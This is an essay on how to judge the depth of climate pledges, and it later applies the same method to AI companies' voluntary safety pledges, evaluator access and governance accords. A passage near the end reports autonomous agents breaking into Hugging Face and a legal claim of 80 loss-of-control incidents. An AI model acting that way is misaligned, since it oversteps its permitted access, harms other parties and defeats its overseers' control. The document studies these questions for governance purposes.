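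Ritz (2022), in *Towards a Methodology for Specifying States' Mitigation Obligations*, sought a way to calculate how much the law requires each state to cut emissions, and judged the tool behind the range to be the "best available approach". The case for it is that a government could more easily reject any single principle than a range drawn from many. Climate Action Tracker also shows the results for each category, so readers can look only at those for responsibility for past emissions. This is harder to do with the label, which covers all seven categories.

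### Do least-cost pathways ask too much of poorer countries?

Emissions cuts are often cheapest in poorer countries, where governments have yet to build much of the power supply. A model that minimises the world's total cost will therefore assign large cuts to countries that did little to cause climate change. Climate Action Tracker uses the domestic pathway to show where cuts should happen and the fair share to show who should pay for them. It rates a poor country's unconditional target and policies against the fair share, and the gap between the fair share and the domestic pathway indicates how much help the country is due.

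In 2021 Climate Action Tracker found that a fair share would not limit Ethiopia's emissions at all, so it gave the country's policies and unconditional target the top label. It rated the conditional target "Highly insufficient", which lowered the overall rating to "Almost sufficient". Ethiopia could raise its rating by offering deeper cuts if others paid for them, an offer that would cost it nothing and might attract donors. But Ethiopia's rating can fall because its government asked for too little money, while donors can give too little without lowering their own ratings, as long as their fair-share label is at least as good as their finance label.

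### Ratings can change when countries do not

Russia submitted its 2030 target in 2020 and has not changed it. In early 2022, Climate Action Tracker's *Russian Federation* (2022) rated the target "Highly insufficient" against the domestic pathway. Climate Action Tracker's current *Russian Federation* rates it "Critically insufficient". The most likely cause is the move to newer IPCC scenarios in 2023, though revised emissions data may have contributed. The benchmark behaves like a dynamic baseline in that the rating of a fixed pledge depends on when the analyst assesses it.

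In early 2026 Climate Action Tracker rated Türkiye's policies against its fair share, but by September it was rating them against the domestic pathway. The label stayed the same, as it did when the projection for 2035 rose. Each label covers a wide band, so most revisions do not change it. The wide bands also hide real progress within a band, and a small revision may still change the label of a country close to a boundary.

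Climate Action Tracker has good reason to revise its benchmarks, since old ones, like UNEP's earlier path to 1.5°C, assume cuts that never happened. To show whether a rating changed because of the country or the method, it would have to publish each new rating under the old method as well. When it changed its rating system in 2021, it published a separate briefing on how the ratings had changed.

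### Four answers in one label

Norway is rated "Almost sufficient", as Ethiopia was in 2021, but for almost opposite reasons. Norway meets the domestic pathway but falls far short of its fair share. It needs to adopt stronger policies and pay for more cuts abroad. Ethiopia easily met its fair share but was far from the domestic pathway, and it needed someone else to pay for cuts at home. The shared label doesn't show this difference. Climate Action Tracker acknowledges part of the problem by giving no warming range for the overall rating, and it publishes the separate ratings alongside the overall one.

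The label also leaves out emissions from exported fuel, which many readers would expect it to include. According to Climate Action Tracker's *Norway*, burning the oil and gas that Norway exports produces more than ten times Norway's own emissions, but the rating excludes them because the countries that burn the fuel count them. One paragraph of the same assessment gives Norway's overall rating as "Insufficient" and links this to its exports, while the label and the rest of the text give "Almost sufficient".

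The label also does not measure how deeply a target cuts emissions. Ethiopia's unconditional target received the top label even though its fair share set no limit on its emissions. Climate Action Tracker does compare targets with current policies in its country assessments, where it notes that Türkiye will easily beat its target. The label alone shows that Türkiye's climate effort is poor, but not that its pledge requires no effort.

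## Do other yardsticks give the same verdict?

Analysts can also judge a pledge by what it would cost, or by whether it keeps pace with the government's long-term target, matches the country's share of a global limit, or meets a legal duty. The same pledge often passes some of these tests and fails others.

### What a pledge costs

A comparison with BAU measures a pledge in tonnes, but a tonne is harder to cut in some countries than in others. Economists therefore estimate the cost of keeping the pledge in two ways. The implied carbon price is the tax per tonne that would just bring emissions down to the pledged level, which equals the cost of cutting the most expensive tonne the country has to cut. The total cost is the cost of all the cuts together, usually given as a share of GDP.

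Suppose two countries each have a GDP of $100 billion. One has to cut 10 million tonnes to keep its pledge, 6 million of them at $20 a tonne and 4 million at $50. Its implied carbon price is $50, and it pays $320 million, or 0.32% of GDP. The other has to cut 40 million tonnes, all at $20 a tonne. Its implied carbon price is only $20, but it pays $800 million, or 0.8% of GDP.

*Comparing emissions mitigation efforts across countries* (Aldy, Pizer and Akimoto, 2016) uses an energy model to compare the first Paris pledges of four large emitters. Its business-as-usual baseline leaves out existing climate policies, so countries get credit for those as well.

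| Measure | United States | EU | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change from 1990 | −15% | −40% | +354% | −28% |
| Change from 2005 | −27% | −35% | +117% | +14% |
| Emissions per unit of GDP, yearly change 2015–2030 | −3.5% | −3.4% | −4.3% | −5.8% |
| Change from BAU in 2030 | −36% | −42% | About 0 | −6% |
| Implied carbon price (dollars per tonne) | 64 | 166 | 0 | 3 |
| Cost as a share of GDP | 0.39% | 0.82% | About 0 | About 0 |

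Russia's pledge ranks second when measured against 1990 emissions, third against 2005 emissions and first on emissions per unit of GDP, yet it would cost almost nothing. The EU's pledge ranks first on every measure except emissions per unit of GDP, where it is narrowly last.

Aldy and colleagues argue that a good measure should capture a country's whole effort, give the same result whoever calculates it, and be available for most countries. None of the six kinds of measure they examined does well on all three. Comparing emissions with a base year does poorly at capturing the whole effort. Cost is closest to what economists mean by effort, but estimates of it depend on a model. They recommend publishing several measures together.

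In *Economic tools to promote transparency and comparability in the Paris Agreement*, Aldy, Pizer and colleagues (2016) showed how much the choice of model matters by testing the first pledges of seven economies with four models. Only three of the models have results for Japan, South Africa and Russia. The table gives the lowest and highest estimates for 2025–2030.

| Economy | Implied carbon price (dollars per tonne) | Cost as a share of GDP |
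|---|---|---|
| Japan | 43 to 283 | 0.13% to 0.47% |
| EU | 45 to 177 | 0.31% to 0.59% |
| United States | 40 to 109 | 0.28% to 0.84% |
| South Africa | 2 to 39 | 0.01% to 2.11% |
| China | 1 to 33 | −0.20% to 1.60% |
| India | 0 to 19 | 0% to 0.59% |
| Russia | 0 to 4 | −0.47% to 0.23% |

In every model, the rich economies have the highest carbon prices. Across the seven models, a country with 10% more income per person has a carbon price about 11% higher. Total cost is not as clearly related to income. In the MERGE model, China has the fifth-highest carbon price but the highest total cost. In WITCH, India has a carbon price of zero and still loses 0.59% of its GDP, more than the EU does.

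A country whose pledge requires no cuts can still lose income in the models, because they assume that all countries keep their pledges at the same time. South Africa's highest cost estimate, 2.11% of GDP, mainly reflects other countries buying less of its coal. It shows how exposed South Africa is to other governments' climate policies, but it is a poor measure of how much its own government promised. The carbon price is a better guide to a country's own effort, but it is not a separate check on the BAU test because the models calculate it from their own BAU projections. If a projection is too high, the price will be too high as well.

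Japan promised a cut of 17–20% from BAU, less than the EU's 25–33%, but in two of the three models that cover Japan, its total cost was within or close to the range for the United States and the EU. Japan has fewer cheap ways to cut emissions, so measuring its pledge by tonnes alone understates its effort.

The carbon price can also be compared with the harm that emissions do. In three of the models, the world carbon price would have been $7–28 a tonne if countries had traded freely to keep all the pledges as cheaply as possible. The US government's average estimate of the damage from one more tonne in 2030 was $57. Aldy and colleagues took this as a sign that the pledges were too weak overall, although Japan's and the EU's own prices were above $57 in some models. These estimates cover only the first round of pledges, and clean energy has become much cheaper since.

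Governments can manipulate cost measures too. A government that charges companies $50 a tonne for carbon can quietly cut their other taxes by the same amount, which economists call fiscal cushioning. It can also appear to be trying hard by choosing wasteful policies. Analysts can guard against this by estimating the lowest cost of reaching the target, as both studies do, but that estimate is lower than what the country will really pay.

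### Fourteen pledges and several tests

*The new NDCs for 2035*, a PBL report (Hooijschuur, den Elzen and colleagues, 2026), compares the unconditional 2035 targets of fourteen G20 members with several benchmarks. It counts the EU as one member and leaves out the United States, which no longer has an active pledge.

Eight of the fourteen countries keep pace with a straight line from their 2030 target to their net-zero target. Canada, Indonesia, Russia and Türkiye fall slightly short, and China and India fall further short. IEA figures for energy emissions are more favourable. Of 41 advanced economies with a net-zero target, 38 have NDCs that keep pace with it.

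This test is easy to pass because the government sets both ends of the line. If a country promises to emit 100 million tonnes in 2030 and nothing in 2060, the line passes through 83 million in 2035. With a looser 2030 target of 130 million, the line would pass through 108 million, and a weaker 2035 pledge would qualify. The test is also unfair to a country whose emissions have not peaked, since a straight line requires them to start falling at once.

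To judge the pledges against a global limit, Hooijschuur and colleagues used least-cost pathways and three rules for sharing out emissions fairly:

- Ability to pay gives richer countries deeper cuts.
- Equal cumulative emissions per person counts past emissions, so a country that has already emitted a lot per person has little left.
- Per capita convergence starts from each country's present emissions and moves gradually to equal emissions per person.

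Only five pledges match any of these allocations for 1.5°C. The EU and United Kingdom pledges match the least-cost pathway and per capita convergence, while those of China, India and Türkiye match equal cumulative emissions. No pledge matches ability to pay. For 2°C, every pledge except Russia's matches at least one allocation.

The table adds a comparison with current policies, for the seven members where the report gives one.

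| | 2035 target against current policies | Keeps pace with own net-zero target | Matches a 1.5°C allocation | Matches a 2°C allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Far below | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU | About the same | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | About the same | Yes | No | Yes |
| South Africa | About the same | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Above | No | Yes | Yes |
| India | Above | No | Yes | Yes |
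| Russia | Above | No | No | No |

Only Russia does badly on every test. Brazil's target requires the most new effort of the seven but matches no 1.5°C allocation. China's and India's targets each match one, although both countries could meet them without new policies. Their results are also the least certain, because neither target is set as a fixed number of tonnes.

Türkiye's target of 694 million tonnes passes a 1.5°C fairness test here, but Climate Action Tracker puts the country's 1.5°C fair share at about 265 million tonnes. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of fairness principle. The test here uses equal cumulative emissions, which favours countries that emitted little in the past, whereas Climate Action Tracker combines that principle with six other categories.

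### Why passing one test says little

Suppose the world must limit its emissions to 100 million tonnes, and consists of a rich country with 20% of the people and most of the emissions, and a poor country with the rest. A rule that starts from present emissions gives the rich country 70 million tonnes and the poor one 30 million. Equal shares per person give them 20 million and 80 million. If each government picks the rule that gives it more, the rich country pledges 70 million and the poor one 80 million. Each pledge matches an allocation that adds up to 100 million, but together they allow 150 million.

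Each rule also produces a range of results. Under equal cumulative emissions the range can be very wide, because it depends on the year analysts start counting emissions, how much weight they give to older emissions, and how soon a country must make up for having emitted too much. With several wide ranges to choose from, a government has a good chance of finding one that includes its pledge.

A single match means little, because the world's pledges together fall far short of 2°C. Thirteen of the fourteen pledges match a 2°C allocation, but Hooijschuur and colleagues estimate that the unconditional NDCs would bring global emissions in 2035 only 8–9% below 2019, when 2°C requires a cut of about 33%. The shortfall is 14–15 billion tonnes, or 10 billion if the 2°C path starts its cuts in 2025 rather than 2020. The loss of the American pledge explains some of the shortfall, but UNEP put that at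 only about 2 billion tonnes.

Even the 8–9% figure assumes that countries on course to beat their targets will do so. If they instead emitted as much as their pledges allow, global emissions would be 6–7 billion tonnes higher, and above their level under current policies.

### Should a fair path start from present emissions?

Most fair-share studies start a country's emissions path at its present level and lower it gradually to the fair level. In *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity*, Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues (2025) object that this rewards countries for having failed to cut emissions, an advantage they call grandfathering. The advantage grows each time analysts update the path.

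Suppose two countries of the same size each have a fair level of 40 million tonnes, which their paths must reach in twenty years. One emits 100 million tonnes a year and has pledged 90 million for 2030. The other emits 10 million and has pledged 20 million. Neither country's emissions change between 2015 and 2025.

| Path starts in | High emitter's allocation for 2030 | Excess of its pledge of 90 | Low emitter's allocation for 2030 | Excess of its pledge of 20 |
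|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 55 | 35 | 32.5 | −12.5 |
| 2020 | 70 | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| 2025 | 85 | 5 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| At the fair level, with no transition | 40 | 50 | 40 | −20 |

Between the 2015 and 2025 assessments, the high emitter's pledge goes from far too weak to nearly fair. The low emitter's pledge goes from fair to insufficient, although it is half the country's fair level. The low emitter also loses room to emit that it could have sold to pay for clean energy.

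The objection applies to one of PBL's tests, per capita convergence, because that rule starts from present emissions. It is also the only fairness rule that the EU and the United Kingdom pass for 1.5°C. Dekker and van Vuuren worked on both publications, so this disagreement about method is between overlapping groups of researchers.

In an earlier version of the study, *Effects of emissions allocations and ambition assessments immediately based on equity*, Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues argue that a country can meet its fair share by cutting what it can at home and paying for the remaining cuts abroad, for example through Article 6. This is their reply to the usual defence of gradual paths, that no country can halve its emissions from one year to the next. A gradual path therefore makes sense as a plan for domestic emissions, but not as a measure of what the country owes.

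This reply is sound in principle, but it depends on cuts abroad being real, and many Joint Implementation credits did not represent real cuts. It also implies very large payments. *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets* estimates that fair shares would require $0.5 trillion to $7.4 trillion of international finance in 2030, depending mostly on which principles and settings analysts choose.

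Robiou du Pont and colleagues calculated immediate fair shares in two ways, one driven in the near term by past emissions and the other by income. Under both, emissions from the United States, Canada and Australia would have to be below zero before 2035. They used the income-driven version to rank the G20 countries and the United Arab Emirates by the gap between pledge and fair share. Dropping a twenty-year transition moved Canada up nine places, Australia eight, and the United States, Japan and South Korea seven each. The EU, Brazil and India hardly moved.

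Another critique supports the same conclusion. *Climate justice and a fair allocation of national greenhouse gas emissions* (2024) examines a published "fair" allocation that gives Australia, Canada, China, Saudi Arabia and South Africa two to three times the emissions per person that it gives India and Ghana.

Immediate fair shares are a poor way to track progress. Robiou du Pont and colleagues find that most countries are either in line with 1.5°C or not even in line with 4°C, so a rich country could double its planned cuts and still not be in line with 4°C.

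### The Traffic Light Assessment

An explicit framework assesses every country by principles stated in advance. One example is the Traffic Light Assessment in *Fair Share Pathways to Combat Global Climate Breakdown*, a report from CVF-V20, a group of countries especially vulnerable to climate change. It compares each country's 2030 target with a fair share based on past emissions and ability to act. Green means the target fits the country's share of a 1.5°C scenario, which may include some overshoot. Yellow means it fits the country's share of a scenario likely to stay below 2°C, and red means it fits neither.

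The Traffic Light Assessment found that most countries, including almost all of the poorest, are doing their fair share for 1.5°C, but nearly all G7 and G20 members are not. PBL found that almost every G20 pledge it examined matches at least one 2°C allocation. The two assessments cover different target years, but the main difference is that PBL reports a match with any of several allocation rules, whereas the Traffic Light Assessment applies the same rule to every country.

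The choice of that one rule still matters. Poor, vulnerable countries do well under this framework, which their own group, CVF-V20, published. The group states that the framework is one among many. It lets readers change some settings, such as whether to count emissions from 1950 or 1990, and reports that these changes make little difference to the findings. But the changes test the findings within only one view of fairness, so they will not persuade a reader who rejects that view.

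A green grade is not evidence of effort either. Robiou du Pont and colleagues found that the fair shares of some countries, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa, may exceed their BAU emissions after 2030, so these countries could get a green grade by pledging BAU.

### What the law requires

In its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice held that governments have limited discretion over the content of their NDCs, that NDCs taken together must make it possible to hold warming to 1.5°C, and that governments must act with due diligence to achieve their NDCs, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. Some governments had argued that the content was up to them, which would have made the Paris Agreement's "highest possible ambition" impossible for a court to judge.

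The standard for a single country is less exact. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025), governments must do their utmost to make their NDCs as ambitious as possible, and what this requires depends on factors such as a country's cumulative emissions and level of development. These factors resemble the fair-share principles of responsibility and capability. The law firm A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis* adds that each NDC must be capable of contributing adequately to the 1.5°C goal, and that a policy adopted as a formality is not enough.

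A collective duty on governments does not determine each one's share. China could cite PBL's results to defend its 2035 target as consistent with equal cumulative emissions, and the EU could cite them to defend its own as consistent with per capita convergence. Both arguments could sound reasonable even though the pledges together would still allow too much in emissions.

Pledges that allow more emissions than current policies would produce are the hardest to defend. A government that expects to emit less than its pledge allows, without any new law, can hardly claim that the pledge is the most it can do. Türkiye could argue more convincingly than Russia that it was being cautious. So a current-policies projection could be useful evidence in court, although the legal standard doesn't mention BAU.

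Advisory opinions are not binding, so the effect will depend on how other courts use this one. Utrecht University's *Countries’ carbon budget math is broken* reports that lawyers increasingly rely on fair-share studies. In a case brought by the Swiss group KlimaSeniorinnen, the European Court of Human Rights held that countries must justify how their pledges are a fair and ambitious contribution. To do so, governments must explain which yardstick they chose. A bias in the studies, such as grandfathering, can therefore affect judgments.

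### The yardsticks side by side

| Yardstick | Question answered | Data needed | How it can be gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut from a base year | How far will emissions fall from a past level? | Emissions inventory | Choose a year with high emissions, or revise the inventory |
| Cut from BAU or current policies | Does the pledge require new effort? | Emissions forecast | Assume fast growth, or leave out existing policies |
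| Implied carbon price | How costly is the hardest tonne to cut? | BAU and an energy model | Inflate the BAU, or offset a carbon tax with other tax cuts |
| Cost as a share of GDP | How much income will the country give up? | BAU and a model of the economy and trade | Inflate the BAU, or choose wasteful policies |
| Path to own net-zero target | Is the country keeping pace with its own plan? | 2030 target and net-zero date | Set a loose 2030 target or a late date |
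| Least-cost global pathway | Where would cuts be cheapest? | Global model scenarios | Choose scenarios that rely on large carbon removal later |
| Fair share starting from present emissions | How fast should the country move to a fair level? | Emissions, population and income | Delay cuts, then ask for a new assessment |
| Immediate fair share | How much does the country owe now? | The same, plus past emissions | Choose the principle or starting year that suits the country |
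| Highest possible ambition | Has the government done its utmost? | Evidence of what it could have done | Plead national circumstances, or cite the most lenient yardstick |

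## What does the climate record teach about measuring AI safety pledges?

The companies that build the most powerful AI models also write their own pledges. They have promised to test models for dangerous abilities, let outsiders check their work, and in some cases stop development if they cannot make a model safe. As with a climate pledge, a company can keep such a promise in full without changing anything it does. Analysts can borrow the climate method and compare the pledge with what the company would have done anyway, but they have no unit like tonnes of emissions to measure the difference.

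### Depth without tonnes

Downs and colleagues defined depth for treaties of any kind, so the idea also applies to AI pledges. The depth of an AI pledge is what it requires a developer to do that the developer would not otherwise have done. Most pledges contain several duties, and the analyst has to judge each one separately because a company may already perform one and never have attempted another.

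Suppose a developer promises to give outside testers three weeks with every new model before release. Its records show that it allowed two weeks for its latest model. Most of its rivals allow one week, and no law requires any. A few months before making the promise, the developer announced that it would soon move to four weeks.

| Baseline | Weeks of access without the pledge | Depth of the pledge (weeks) |
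|---|---|---|
| The developer's documented practice on the signing date | 2 | 1 |
| Common industry practice | 1 | 2 |
| Existing legal duties | 0 | 3 |
| The developer's stated plans | 4 | −1 |

The developer's documented practice is usually the best starting point for a baseline, because it shows whether the pledge requires the company to change. However, practice at AI companies can change within months, so a baseline fixed on the signing date may make a pledge look more ambitious than it is. If the developer had allowed no outside testing two models ago, one week for the next model and two for the latest, it might well have reached three weeks without a pledge.

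A baseline drawn from industry practice shows how a developer compares with its rivals, but not whether its pledge requires it to change. A company that already allows five weeks for testing could make the same pledge, get credit for two weeks of depth, and then cut its testing. This baseline is most useful when a developer has published little about its own practice.

If the baseline is what the law requires, almost any voluntary pledge looks ambitious, because only a promise to obey the law adds nothing. A company's stated plans are the closest equivalent to a country's own business-as-usual (BAU) projection, and they are as easy to manipulate. A developer that keeps its plans secret until it signs will seem to have changed course because of the pledge, while one that announced the same plans earlier will get no credit.

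### Four loopholes

The main ways in which climate pledges turn out to be empty all have an equivalent in AI.

| Loophole | Climate example | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Promising what is already happening | Russia's Kyoto limit, far above its emissions | A developer that has a safety policy promises to adopt one |
| Setting the limit far above the expected path | Pakistan's target, based on 9% growth a year | A developer promises to stop at a capability far beyond that of its present models |
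| Letting the baseline move | A BAU target that rises after a boom | A duty to pause lapses if competitors have not accepted it |
| Revising the definitions | Brazil's first target, which loosened when its 2005 emissions were re-estimated upwards | A developer redefines the danger levels, or the safeguards it owes at each |

A high threshold in an AI pledge may soon require a great deal even if it requires nothing today, because capabilities rise quickly. Suppose a developer promises to stop when a model scores eight times as high as its current models on some test of dangerous ability. The developer would reach that threshold in one year if scores double every four months, or in three years if they double every year. Russia's Kyoto limit, by contrast, never came close to constraining the country. An analyst should therefore compare a threshold with the models the developer expects to build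 while the pledge is in force, and check whether the developer can raise the threshold before reaching it.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government, which organised the agreement with South Korea, the signatories promised "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy models if they could not sufficiently reduce the risks. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarises the text as three outcomes for companies to achieve, which concern managing severe risks, accountability inside the company, and openness with the public. Each company was to publish a safety framework that set its own thresholds for intolerable risk.

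Anthropic already had a safety framework when it signed the Seoul summit's pledge to publish one. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as the first of its kind, dates from September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so four days before the summit. Measured against these three companies' own practice, the duty to publish a framework had almost no depth. Signatories without a framework had to write one, which is a modest but real change. The duty was therefore hot air for some signatories and new for others, much as Kyoto's limits were.

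The promise not to build or release a model with intolerable risks is harder to assess. Few companies would knowingly release a product they considered intolerably dangerous, if only for fear of lawsuits, so the promise matters mainly in borderline cases, where a company might otherwise persuade itself that the risk was acceptable. Each company chooses its own threshold, so it also decides which cases are borderline.

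Laws have since changed the comparison. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that company safety frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework, so the same pledge would add nothing on that point if a covered company made it today. In May 2024 neither state law existed, and the EU's had not yet taken effect.

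An analyst using today's law as the baseline would call the Seoul pledge empty, partly because the pledge had succeeded. The solution, as with current-policies projections, is to keep the baseline from the signing date. Companies that signed late need a later baseline. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025, when publishing a framework was no longer unusual.

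### Anthropic's promise to pause

The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each required. GovAI describes it as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy's wording, as quoted by PC Gamer, was less direct: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its ability to follow its safety procedures.

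In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0, which dropped this commitment. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor quoted one executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

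A simple formula shows how much such a condition can matter:

**expected extra pause = chance that safeguards are late × chance that the promise still applies × extra months of pause**

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer's next model will be ready before its safeguards, and that finishing the safeguards would take four months. If the company would wait one month without a promise, then promising to wait for the safeguards adds three months of delay. The 30% figure and the other probabilities in the table are invented.

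| Form of the promise | Chance that it still applies | Expected extra pause (months) |
|---|---|---|
| The developer always keeps it | 100% | 0.9 |
| The developer may drop it under pressure | 50% | 0.45 |
| It applies only if the developer has a clear lead | 33% | 0.3 |

The old and new policies may differ less than their wording suggests. The old one seemed to belong in the first row, but Anthropic has since dropped it, so the second row described it better. The third row may be too generous, since safeguards are most likely to be late when rivals are close behind and a developer is hurrying. The developer also judges for itself whether it has a lead.

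Anthropic's reasoning has a parallel in the climate record. Aichele and Felbermayr found that Kyoto targets lowered emissions at home, but emissions from producing imports made up the difference. Similarly, a careful developer that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead, leaving the world no safer. If so, the old promise was deep but might have achieved little. No one can test this, because it depends on what rivals would have done during a pause that never happened.

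Anthropic could still stop without having promised to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Because the chief executive said this, it counts as a stated plan, and the baseline should include some pausing. His condition is much harder to meet than the old one, which required a pause whenever safeguards were late.

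Anthropic offered more disclosure in place of the pause, and it presents version 3.0 as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic 2026). The policy provides for a published safety roadmap, regular Risk Reports on the dangers of the company's models, and external review. These duties also have depth, but an analyst has no common measure for comparing them with a lost month of pause.

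Anthropic has also changed the policy often. The July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Anthropic publishes most of the recent ones with a redline, a copy that marks every change, but it lists none for version 3.0, which rewrote the policy. An analyst judging whether Anthropic keeps its policy therefore has to specify the version and judge its depth against the practice on the date it took effect.

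### Promises to let evaluators in

In July 2026, autonomous agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cited the attack as one of two reasons to slow AI progress. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) adds that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Infobae also points out that giving outsiders access is not the same as slowing development.

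Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four layers:

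- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this

The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method.

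The accord is shallow for OpenAI because it requires little beyond the company's existing practice. OpenAI already ran internal evaluations, its board had set up a safety committee in 2024, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company citing "years of work with third party evaluators". Only the duty to have outsiders assess the company's controls may go further, since much of the earlier work examined the models. The accord may be deeper for a signatory with fewer of these arrangements.

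The September promises went further than past practice. In the year before, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reviewing a company's report is much less intrusive than working inside the company. Across the industry, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before release, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes. Apollo Research is one of OpenAI's evaluators, so it has an interest in arguing for embedded evaluators, but its account of past practice is not in dispute.

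Both companies then had to turn "employee-like access" into contract terms. The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR with those in OpenAI's first phase, announced on 16 November.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR employees | Staff of Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for the company's own risk teams | Some of the resources its researchers use, depending on the evaluation |
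| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Narrow scopes and no internal Slack messages, according to a critic |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question | Agreed rules on publication and disclosure periods |

*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, describes Anthropic's terms. It also gives rare evidence of what would have happened without the deal. Both companies had previously sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. If Anthropic wanted that control and gave it up, the promise probably changed what it did. METR's terms are an exception, though. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, works under narrower terms and needs Anthropic's approval to publish,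 so counting evaluators would overstate how much scrutiny the company has accepted.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticizes OpenAI's terms in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

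Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concludes that the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but not Altman's promise. OpenAI presents it as support for its commitments under the accord, and he suspects that OpenAI is retreating from the stronger pledge. The assessors still have more access than outsiders usually had a year earlier. If he is right, the same conduct met a pledge that required little and fell short of one that required a lot. A score that counted only broken promises would therefore be better for OpenAI if Altman had never made his promise.

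### Do scorecards measure compliance or depth?

The most detailed attempt to score voluntary AI commitments, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), measures compliance. It uses public evidence to grade 16 companies on the eight commitments that the Biden administration secured in 2023. The average company earned a little over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest. Most companies scored nothing on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

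A score of this kind does not subtract what a company was doing before it signed, so a developer that had always tested its own models earns full marks for promising to test them. A high average could therefore mean that the commitments were easy. Low marks are ambiguous too. Companies may score badly on protecting model weights because the commitment is demanding, or because they keep their security measures secret.

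Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports a simpler check by Politico. Four developers had agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to let governments test models before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. This check also measures compliance. The missed promises suggest that the pledge required something new, since companies rarely fail to do what they already do, but they could also reflect a dispute over terms or a slow start.

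The existing scorecards could be adapted to measure depth. Analysts would use the same rubric to grade each company on the day it signs and again a year later, then compare the change with that of companies that did not sign. Economists used this difference-in-differences method on Kyoto, and it would have the same problem with self-selection here.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Climate analysts can add and subtract emissions because a tonne emitted in Norway warms the planet as much as a tonne emitted in Pakistan. AI safety duties have no common unit. An analyst can compare three weeks of testing with two, but cannot say whether the extra week makes up for weaker security. Nobody can add up developers' pledges and compare the total with a safe limit either, because one careless company might cause a disaster however careful the others are.

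The lack of a unit also means that no one can buy the unused room in a developer's pledge and use it, as buyers could with Kyoto's surplus allowances. An empty AI pledge instead does harm by making governments think they do not need a law.

Practice inside companies is also harder to observe than national emissions, which statisticians can estimate from fuel sales. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. A company's documents can make its practice look better than it is. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, says the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. If that is true, an analyst who used OpenAI's published policies as the baseline would have set it too high and underestimated how much a new safety pledge demanded.

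Embedded evaluators with access to a company's internal systems could fix part of this problem by recording what the company does on the day it signs a pledge. This would give analysts the baseline they usually lack. Amodei calls evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and the same records would help measure the depth of a pledge. But the evaluators still depend on the company's consent, and in these cases the company also chose them.

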